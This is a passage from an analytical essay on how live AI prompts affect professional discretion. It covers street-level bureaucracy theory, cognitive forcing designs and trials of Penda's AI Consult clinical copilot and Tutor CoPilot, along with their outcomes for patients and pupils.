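The loss described so far falls mainly on the practitioner, but the political scientist Michael Lipsky gives reasons in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) to think the public has a stake too. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, judges and social workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. Lipsky argues that their decisions add up to the policy citizens actually get. If a city's police let most speeding drivers off with a warning, the city's policy on speeding is lenient, whatever the statute says.

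More rules can't remove this discretion, mainly because many situations are too complicated and people want officials to consider individual circumstances. No officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Uniform sentences might reduce unfairness between defendants, but the public also wants the law to take account of each defendant's situation. Rules can also become so numerous and contradictory that workers have to choose which ones to enforce.

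Discretion is hard to eliminate even in tightly regulated organisations. US veterans' hospitals could once treat only patients they admitted, with an exception for people who needed tests before an expected admission. Few people on the pre-admission lists were admitted, and Lipsky infers that doctors were using the exception to treat patients who needed care but not a hospital stay. After the system began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the outpatient programme.

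Resources are also short. A teacher should respond to each child but has a whole class, and a welfare worker has too many files, so both invent shortcuts. A live prompt is an excellent shortcut, and an overloaded caseworker needs no order to accept the suggested wording. When thousands of caseworkers accept it, the people who designed the prompts have made the policy. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society wasn't ready to let machines and fixed formats make decisions about people.

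Zacka argues in *When the State Meets the Street* that public policy works properly only if front-line workers can act as "sensible moral agents", who interpret vague instructions and find compromises between competing values. The designers of a prompt can weigh values too, but only in general terms and without meeting the client.

### The argument step by step

Together these writers supply an argument that doesn't depend on bad prompts or hostile managers:

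1. A prompt shapes what the practitioner notices.
2. Much of professional judgment consists of noticing, because a practitioner has to decide what the problem is before solving it.
3. When time is short and others may see the record, it is easier to follow a prompt than to depart from it.
4. Practitioners therefore follow most prompts, even when they are formally free to refuse.
5. Judgment that practitioners rarely use weakens, and newcomers never develop it.
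6. Employers come to rely on the prompts and cut back the training, time and pay that independent judgment needs.
7. The practitioner keeps the title and loses the judgment.

Researchers could test the effect on noticing fairly directly by showing practitioners the same recorded encounter with and without prompts and asking what they saw. A prompt can also widen attention, which weakens the argument. A clinician loses nothing when AI Consult flags a detail missing from the patient's history. The models' narrower range of choices in the think-aloud study hints that prompts may instead narrow attention, but the researchers didn't measure what a tutor notices after a month of reading suggestions.

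The idea that judgment is largely noticing is more a definition than a finding, and it is truer of some encounters than others. Schön distinguished a "high, hard ground", where known techniques fit the problem, from a "swampy lowland" of confusing situations that often matter more to people. A doctor who recognises measles is on the high ground, and so is a support agent whose customer can't log in. Much ordinary work is like this, and a practitioner who accepts prompts for easy cases may have more attention left for hard ones.

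The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that because prompts are easier to follow, professionals will mostly follow them. Adherence is easy to log, and the early evidence doesn't fit the claim well. FEV's tutors mostly didn't use Tutor CoPilot, and Penda's clinicians often ignored correct advice. But both groups had versions that gave advice only when they pressed a button. A proper test needs automatic prompts, heavy caseloads and a manager who reads the log. If the argument is right, professionals in those conditions should accept a larger share of prompts as their caseload rises, even when the quality of the prompts stays the same.

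Tests of unassisted performance can show whether unused judgment weakens, but people also learn from good examples, so the same prompts might build skill. The prediction about employers would take years to check, through pay, entry requirements, training budgets and the length of appointments. This step matters most to Braverman, but it depends more on the employer than on the software, and it would fail where an employer kept training and staffing as they were.

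The conclusion is hard to test as it stands, because "loses the judgment" suggests that practitioners either have discretion or don't. A study would have to find out how often they depart from prompts and what happens to them when they do.

### Harmful discretion and surviving discretion

The argument also depends on the judgment being worth keeping, and Lipsky gives reasons to doubt that it is. He describes prison guards who report inmates for "silent insolence", which can mean little more than a dirty look. He also says that street-level workers at their worst "give in to favoritism, stereotyping, and routinizing". A caseworker following a prompt might treat a client they dislike better.

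Research on British social work supports the same conclusion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (Evans and Harris, 2004) reviews studies of the community care reforms of the early 1990s, which were meant to fit services to people's needs while controlling costs. One study found that social workers applied priority systems inconsistently, which undermined the aim of helping those in most need, and that they failed to involve the people they were assessing. Another found that in some teams informal judgments reinforced the pressure to ration care.

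Defenders of discretion can answer that Lipsky blamed the conditions of the work, in which people with impossible caseloads start to process clients in bulk. Prompts don't shorten the queue, and a manager who sees encounters getting quicker may add more of them. But some practitioners would be glad to have less discretion. PA Times' *Ambiguity and Accountability* notes that public servants feel less stress under standard procedures because they know what to do and face less second-guessing.

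Evans and Harris mainly dispute the claim that discretion has gone. They were answering writers such as David Howe, who argued in 1991 that managers, budgets and the law determined everything of substance in social work and left practitioners only matters of style. They reply that more rules can create more choice, because somebody has to decide which rule applies. Suppose a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital. A social worker could treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment, which might bring in the Mental Health Act, or as a request for better care at home, which falls under different legislation. Style isn't trivial either, because once an older person qualifies for residential care, the choice of home matters most to them.

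Evans and Harris borrow an image from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, a space that exists only because restrictions surround it. On this view one can ask how large the space is and which rules surround it, so they treat discretion as a matter of degree, and as neither good nor bad in itself.

Evans and Harris also distinguish what managers intend from what they achieve. One local authority audited 307 cases and found that care managers had used its grid for scoring risk and need very consistently. The care managers may have been complying, or they may all have been bending the grid in the same direction to get people help. Evans and Harris lean towards the second explanation, on anecdotal evidence. A high rate of adherence to AI prompts could hide similar behaviour if practitioners have learned to describe cases in ways that produce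 the prompts they want.

Their reply is still weaker for live AI than it was for written procedures. The room for choice they describe comes largely from vague or conflicting rules and from work that managers can't see. A live prompt is already fitted to the case, so it leaves less to interpret, and the system can record whether the practitioner followed it. The English teacher who simplified the slides got into trouble because an observer happened to be in the room, but software that listens to every lesson would always be present.

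Managers also have choices, and in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* Evans criticises Lipsky for neglecting those choices. When Penda's team decided how readily a red alert should fire, it made a judgment that individual clinicians used to make at each visit.

Practitioners probably keep some discretion through what they type. A clinician who wants a green tick from AI Consult can learn which notes produce one. British assessors had a similar incentive where eligibility rules were tight, because rating a client as more dependent made the client more likely to get a service. This discretion can be kind to the client, but it makes the record less accurate and worsens any later prompt that draws on it.

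Evans and Harris also describe workers who deny having any discretion, because they don't want the blame for deciding which of several needy people gets help. With a prompt, these workers could still make the decision themselves but tell the client that the system made it.

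## The case that the design of the prompt decides

Suppose a child tells a tutor that 15 minus 6 is 11. One version of the software shows the tutor a finished reply to send. Another shows the same reply only after the tutor chooses what the child probably did wrong. The child reads the same words either way, but choosing makes the tutor form a diagnosis, which the tutor can then check against the reply. Without that step, the tutor mostly practises sending replies.

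People who think the effects of prompts depend on design accept that prompts can spread expertise and can also take judgment out of the work. They think the result depends on how the advice reaches the practitioner. It can come on request or automatically, before or after the practitioner has formed a view, as one answer or several, and with or without reasons. The amount of advice can also stay constant or decrease as the practitioner improves.

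### How Penda rebuilt AI Consult

Penda's tool was already giving good advice before clinicians made much use of it. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers auditing the first version gave 85 of 100 responses four or five points out of five. Yet clinicians pressed the button in only a little over half of visits. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, explains in Park's *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (2025) that clinicians didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need it.

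Messages need to be short for clinicians who have no time, and they need to appear unasked for clinicians who see no need for help. Those clinicians will soon stop reading if the messages appear when there is nothing to correct. The second version tries to meet both needs by running in the background and interrupting only for serious problems. Korom compares it to a senior doctor reviewing a trainee's plan, and Korom says "it's not dictating what the care is".

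OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but left out the anaemia shown by blood results in the same record. The copilot, AI Consult, pointed to the results and recommended adding the anaemia to the plan and looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician's final notes listed iron deficiency anaemia as well as tonsillitis. A critic could fairly object that the software, not the clinician, noticed the anaemia, though a defender would reply that the clinician had already had the chance to notice it and hadn't.

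Small details of the interface mattered. Penda's first build of the new version had only red pop-ups and could not raise a moderate problem without stopping the clinician, so the team added the yellow bell. The build also showed nothing when all was well, which left clinicians waiting in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to fix this. For a while, acknowledging a red alert about one part of the notes made the software check the part the clinician was still writing, which set off another red alert about unfinished work.

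The green tick may reassure clinicians too much, since it means only that the model detected no problem. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found treatment errors in about a third of visits that ended green for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended red.

Automatic alerts also changed very little at first. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also ran silently on the notes of clinicians who didn't have the tool, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both. Red alerts didn't appear reliably in those early weeks, and clinicians often ignored the ones that did because they didn't know how much they mattered.

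Penda then changed several things at once. Engineers cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds. Coaches taught clinicians to type during the visit, since some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone for medicine. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool and coached individuals. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest, although the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

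This is good evidence that delivery matters, but it doesn't show that the interface determines the outcome. Faster responses, coaching and comparison with colleagues were introduced together, and the data can't separate their effects. The comparison with colleagues also makes AI Consult less gentle than the phrase "safety net" suggests, because clinicians learned that the clinic's leaders could see how many red alerts clinicians left unresolved.

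In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same tool without extra incentives or enforcement. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated more than 90% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in about 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. They evidently still felt free to decide whether to follow the advice, whether or not they chose well.

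### Thinking before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used methods that stop people from accepting the first plausible answer, such as checklists, or a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Designers of AI tools call these methods cognitive forcing functions, and they make the user think before going on.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that most later work cites. In it, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, and the researchers made it misread the meal a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion,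 make their own choice first with the chance to revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the software appeared to process the image. Another group had no AI.

| Group | Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, or following wrong advice. On questions where the AI had misread the meal, 64% of answers followed its suggestion when it appeared at once, compared with 48% under forcing. People with no AI still did far better on those questions. The two AI groups did equally well overall, so participants under forcing must have lost about as much on the good suggestions as they gained on the bad ones.

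The main difficulty in judging forcing by accuracy is that the gain depends on how often the advice is wrong, and it was roughly zero when the advice was wrong one time in four. With a more accurate AI, forcing could make the practitioner's answers slightly worse. The case for forcing would then have to rest on catching the rare dangerous error, or on what the practitioner learns.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first beats a button or a delay. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They were also slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often, though that difference could be chance. People who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, which is a problem for designers who rely on customer feedback.

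#### Doctors with a stronger AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied when 70 US doctors saw advice from a customised version of GPT-4 as they worked through written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other group answered first and pasted their answers into the software, which returned its own view and a table of agreements and disagreements. These doctors then had to either revise their answers or keep them.

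Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and doctors who answered first scored 82% after revising, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI the doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher, a significant difference. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when doctors saw the AI first and 688 when they answered first, or 723 once the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Nearly everyone in both groups enjoyed using the tool.

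So deciding first took more time here and did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the AI gave little bad advice to resist, since on its own it scored slightly higher than either group of doctors. But it did give some: among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's advice and rose in 52.

Another reason is that the AI's second opinion wasn't independent. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the software instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answer. A designer could fix this by having the model record its answer before it sees the doctor's. AI Consult can't easily do that, because it works from notes in which the clinician has already framed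 the problem.

#### What an early answer protects against

Timing can still matter a great deal when the advice is bad. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made decisions against a countdown, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, and a recommendation appeared partway through. The recommendation was wrong in 70 of the recorded decisions. In 58 of these, the participant had already answered, and only three changed their answer, two of them for the worse. In the other 12, the participant answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and half got it wrong. The numbers are small, and people who answer early may be surer of themselves. Of the 58 early answers, 27 were initially wrong.

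Advice that comes first may also keep people from admitting they are stuck. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people in a study declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the 1% to only 7%, though it also made them more willing to override the AI. Schön's children lifted the blocks because they had run out of ideas, and a practitioner who always has a suggestion on the screen may never reach that point.

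Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call low "need for cognition". If forcing mostly helps people who would have thought hard anyway, it could widen the gap between practitioners that prompts were meant to close.

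The wording of the interruption matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its design by surveying users would probably have chosen the less effective one.

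### One answer or several, with or without reasons

Comparing several options should exercise more judgment than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Tutor CoPilot, for example, offers three replies. But a list can also narrow thinking, because people may choose the best item on it without asking what it leaves out.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares three forms of AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommended one treatment, listed options to consider, or listed options to avoid. Half the advice was deliberately poor. When given options to consider, participants moved towards the AI's list by about the same amount whether the list was good or bad, which isn't what one would expect if a list made people weigh the choices. Options to avoid changed decisions least,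 but when the AI warned against a good plan, the share of participants choosing it still fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

People often take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, when they could use it to check the recommendation. Everyone in the meal experiment's "shown at once" group saw the AI's reasons, but they found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so reasons should reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easier than doing the task alone. Its five studies, with 731 participants, supported this.

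This test is hard for live prompts to pass because the client is waiting. A prompt that points to one fact can pass, as when AI Consult names the blood result that the diagnosis did not account for, but a paragraph of fluent argument fails. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one doctor noticed that the AI had wrongly claimed a patient had a fever, because the case notes gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold. The doctor could catch the error by checking one number, without following the AI's reasoning.

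### Support that fades

Teachers use the word "scaffolding" for help that they mean to take away. Live prompting could work this way, giving a new tutor full replies, then hints, then nothing unless something goes wrong. The difficulty is deciding when to move to the next stage and who should make that decision.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) discusses tools that adapt to the user. A novice may benefit when a tool withholds its suggestion, because this leaves room to reason, while an expert who can already judge the advice may find the wait tedious. This conflicts with the case for spreading expertise, in which novices need the advice most, but both can be true because advice helps the novice's current client and withholding it may help later ones. De Jong also points out that a tool must assess people's competence to adapt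 to them, which takes away some of their control over their own development.

AI Consult interrupts only when it finds a problem, so its prompts fade a little without anyone planning it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check on some part of the notes came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed level among clinicians without it. The clinicians with the tool may have become better at medicine or better at writing notes that pass the checks.

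Penda could also fade the tool deliberately. The silent mode that it used for its comparison group could hide prompts from clinicians who no longer need them for, say, tonsillitis, and bring them back if errors rose. Sarah Kiptinness, Penda's head of medical services, told Park that the company wants to tell clinicians individually where they are strong and where they should study. But Korom doubts that Penda would want its clinicians to be "completely without this". Keeping the prompts is reasonable when they guard against dangerous mistakes. Airlines don't phase out checklists for experienced pilots, and patients treated without the prompts don't benefit from what their clinician learns by working alone.

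### The objection that nobody will pay for slowness

De Jong raises the hardest practical problem, which is that employers adopt AI to make work faster and reflection slows it down. A participant in a 15-minute online study may put up with the extra step, but a professional with a target to meet has a reason to skip it. A vendor that builds in the step also faces rivals who can sell the same advice without it.

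The extra 92 seconds per case in the trial with doctors is the difference between nearly six cases an hour and five. Njeri, the Nairobi clinician, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on, and that the tool's recommendations help about half the time. It would be hard to ask that team to write a justification before every prompt.

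Another problem is that people who answer the same reflective question many times a day may learn to get past it without thinking, as they do with security warnings. De Jong also raises the possibility that professionals who reflect only when software prompts them will lose the habit of reflecting on their own.

Supporters of careful design have a good answer to the objection that friction takes time, which is to add it where it is most useful. Most of AI Consult's checks need no response, and only a red alert stops the clinician. Reflection can also come from work people already do. Penda's clinicians have to record a diagnosis anyway, so they commit to a view before the prompt with almost no extra work. Tutors in a chat window write no such notes, so a tool designed to get their diagnosis first would have to ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions suggests that asking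 can take little effort, though their users had a document in front of them and no child waiting for a reply.

Their answer on employers is weaker. Some employers have a reason to accept a slower tool. In Penda's first study the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, mostly because clinicians spent longer on visits with many alerts, and Penda still wanted to keep the tool. In the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not last. But Penda already audits its care and treats errors as its own problem. A call centre that measures chats per hour sees the delay immediately and may never see that it protects workers' judgment.

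De Jong therefore asks whether the answer lies in interface design or in the policies of employers and governments. A regulator could require professionals to commit to a view before they see an AI's advice on high-stakes decisions, as hospitals require checklists before surgery. The regulator would need better evidence than now exists, because most of the experiments lasted a single session and few tested practitioners with a client present.

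## Do clients do better when practitioners are prompted?

Prompts usually improve what practitioners produce. Support agents close more chats, and clinicians write fuller notes. Researchers have found it much harder to show that customers, pupils and patients benefit, partly because following people for months costs more than reading records. Scripted teaching has been studied for longer, and some studies found very large gains for pupils, but the schools with the largest gains also changed much more than what teachers said.

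### Chats closed and quizzes passed

The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave its AI assistant to agents in stages, so the researchers could compare those of the 5,172 agents who had it with those still waiting. This is less reliable than assigning the assistant at random, because if managers had picked agents who were already improving to go first, the assistant would look better than it was.

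Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, but the share of chats that ended with the problem solved rose only a little. The 15% figure therefore mostly measures the employer's gain, although customers did get help somewhat faster. Customers also wrote more politely and asked for a manager less often, which suggests that they thought the help had improved. The researchers describe the model only as a recent version of OpenAI's GPT family, and it can't be newer than April 2023, the date of their first draft.

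Tutor CoPilot, which ran on GPT-4, had a stronger test because Wang and colleagues randomly chose which of 783 tutors would get it. The tutors taught 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools in a southern US district. Children qualified for tutoring by scoring below grade level. Because pairings changed, a child might have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in the next. The researchers therefore compared 4,136 sessions rather than two groups of children.

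Each lesson ended with a short test, which FEV called an exit ticket. The tutor couldn't help with it, and the child had to pass before starting the next topic. Children passed in 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't have the tool and in 66% of sessions with tutors who did. The 66% figure includes sessions in which the tutor had the tool but didn't use it, which were about 70% of the sessions with tutors who had it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by about 14 percentage points, assuming that having it made no difference when a tutor didn't use it. If a tutor learned a good question from the tool on Monday and asked it unaided on Wednesday, that assumption would be wrong and the true effect of each use would be smaller.

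The chat logs are consistent with the test results. The researchers trained classifiers to sort about 240,000 tutor messages by teaching strategy. Tutors with the tool had about 10% higher odds of asking a child to explain their reasoning and about 10% lower odds of offering generic praise such as "That's a good try!"

There is much less evidence on outcomes after the lesson. Children in both groups gave similar answers when asked whether their tutor cared about them and whether they could learn hard maths. These surveys may have had little room to show a gain, since children whose tutors didn't have the tool already rated them at about 4.7 out of 5.

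Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool mainly by a standardised maths test at the end of the school year. But few children spent most of their sessions with prompted tutors, and the estimated effect on test scores was almost exactly zero. The margin of error was about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) either way, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

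They projected the gain in year-end scores instead. FEV recommended at least 30 sessions a year, so four extra passes per hundred sessions comes to 1.2 per child. In the previous year's records, each extra pass was associated with a year-end score about 0.02 standard deviations higher. The expected gain is therefore 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

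Even this projection may be too high. Children who pass more of these tests may also be working harder, so an extra pass that came from a better-prompted tutor might bring a smaller gain. But tutors seldom used the tool, and the projection would rise to 0.084 if they had used it in every session. Confirming a gain of 0.024 would take a year-long trial with about 16,000 pupils. The tool costs around $20 per tutor per year, so a gain too small to detect could still be worth the money, but nobody has shown that there is one.

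### Better notes

The studies of live prompting in medicine show most clearly how a practitioner's work can improve without any visible change in clients. In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits and asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 of those visits. The physicians didn't know the study was about AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as an error.

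| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These are large improvements for cheap software, though the error rate was very high to begin with. The two columns imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, praised how Penda introduced the tool but warned that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the gains. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

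The raters often disagreed. When two physicians judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because when raters don't know which group a visit belongs to, their disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller and is unlikely to create a false one.

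The notes are a bigger problem. Raters saw only what clinicians typed, and by the end of the study clinicians with AI Consult typed about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer would look careless. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits, and the models' ratings showed a bigger fall in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' ratings did. One possible reason they mention is that a language model was already checking the notes during visits, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model scores well.

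Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), and some of them had probably got the drug they came for.

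#### A doctor in the next room

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had doctors grade care plans for patients the doctors had examined themselves. In early 2025, community health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, sent it to a language model, read the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, which for ethical reasons was not based on either version of the plan. Later the doctor graded both versions without being told which one had had AI help.

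The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the AI's advice, and after 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them provide better care. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients agreed that it had helped, and judged that the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points after the AI's comments.

The doctors who had met those 59 patients saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Across the wider sample, they found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice reduced that share by less than one percentage point. The revised plans were a little less likely to leave out a needed medicine (by 2.5 points) or a needed instruction (by 2.2 points). They also included more pointless tests, about 10 per hundred patients, up from 8.

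The academics may have been right, rather than misled by tidy notes. Most of the disagreement seems to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and perhaps took the long-term danger more seriously. The doctors on site may have known that a patient had come about something else, or doubted that the patient would keep taking the tablets.

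The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a note, support the on-site doctors' judgment. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The AI's comments led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive, although about 11% of the screened patients had anaemia. They also added 15 tests for urinary infection, of which one was positive. The malaria advice was more useful, leading health workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative. They also dropped one that would have been positive, because a health worker misapplied the advice. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so it provides little evidence about the months when malaria matters most.

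The model's advice fell short partly because it could work only from what the health worker had noticed and typed. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's description of the patient's symptoms instead, its suggestions about tests came closer to the doctor's own choices. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's, so better notes would have solved only some of the problem.

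### The Penda trial

If notes can mislead, it is better to follow the patients, as Agweyu and colleagues did at Penda between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. AI Consult ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

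The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians then decided which events counted as failures. Neither group knew which clinicians had the tool.

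The notes improved again. In a physician review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan. Patients didn't measurably benefit. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

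The two groups were about equally good at prescribing antibiotics correctly, diagnosing high blood pressure and spotting malnutrition in children, and their patients were equally satisfied. With the tool, the clinics spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics. That more than covered the 4 cents it cost to run the model, though the 4 cents doesn't include staff and software costs.

#### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

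Patients did slightly worse with the tool in the raw percentages but better in the adjusted odds ratio. The raw gap is only eight patients and neither difference is statistically significant, so the reversal is less dramatic than it looks. But quoting only one of the figures could easily give the wrong impression.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the split varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If Zimmerman patients tend to do worse whoever treats them, because they are sicker or come back more readily, the raw totals make AI Consult look worse than it is.

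An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool helps in both clinics but looks harmful overall because most of the patients who got it were at the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure avoids it by accounting for each clinic's failure rate. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with an unusually high failure rate doesn't dominate the total. Confirming that this happened at Penda would require the failure counts for each clinic and clinician.

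The adjusted figure is the better one to use because it fits the trial's design, and further adjustment for factors such as patients' age and clinicians' experience gives a similar result (0.72). Agweyu and colleagues also report that their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. These estimates aren't independent, because the method pulls each one towards the average, so 14 out of 16 is weaker support than it sounds.

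#### What the trial could have missed

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only comments on notes. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The researchers also could not reach 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, a difference that matters a little because each group had only about a hundred failures.

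Penda may also have been a hard place to show a benefit. It already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and the trial added no pressure to use the tool. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 13% once Penda was pressing clinicians to use the tool.

Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. Michigan Public reported that a clinician caught an infant's heart defect with AI Consult's help. If the clinician had sent the infant home, the child might have seemed well enough for 14 days, and nobody would have recorded a failure.

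Most of the benefit may come from preventing rare, serious errors like that one. In Kano, the share of plans in the most harmful category fell by about one percentage point from 3%, although the evidence is borderline. In Penda's earlier study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The software, running silently, had flagged the case red several times. An infant with low oxygen also died in the group with the tool, in the early weeks when red alerts didn't always appear. Korom and colleagues think correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths, and they found no case in which its advice caused harm. Two cases can't show how often the tool would prevent a death. In the later trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went into hospital. Detecting a modest difference in events this rare would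 take a trial of more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to attempt one.

### Scripts in the classroom

Unlike the AI studies, studies of scripted teaching have tracked pupils for years. Gray-Lobe and colleagues compared winners and losers of a nationwide lottery for scholarships to Bridge schools in Kenya. Because chance decided who won, the two groups should have been alike at the start. After two years at Bridge, primary pupils were ahead by the equivalent of 0.89 extra years of schooling, and pre-primary pupils by 1.48 years. Bridge pupils' scores were also closer together, and fewer of them repeated a grade.

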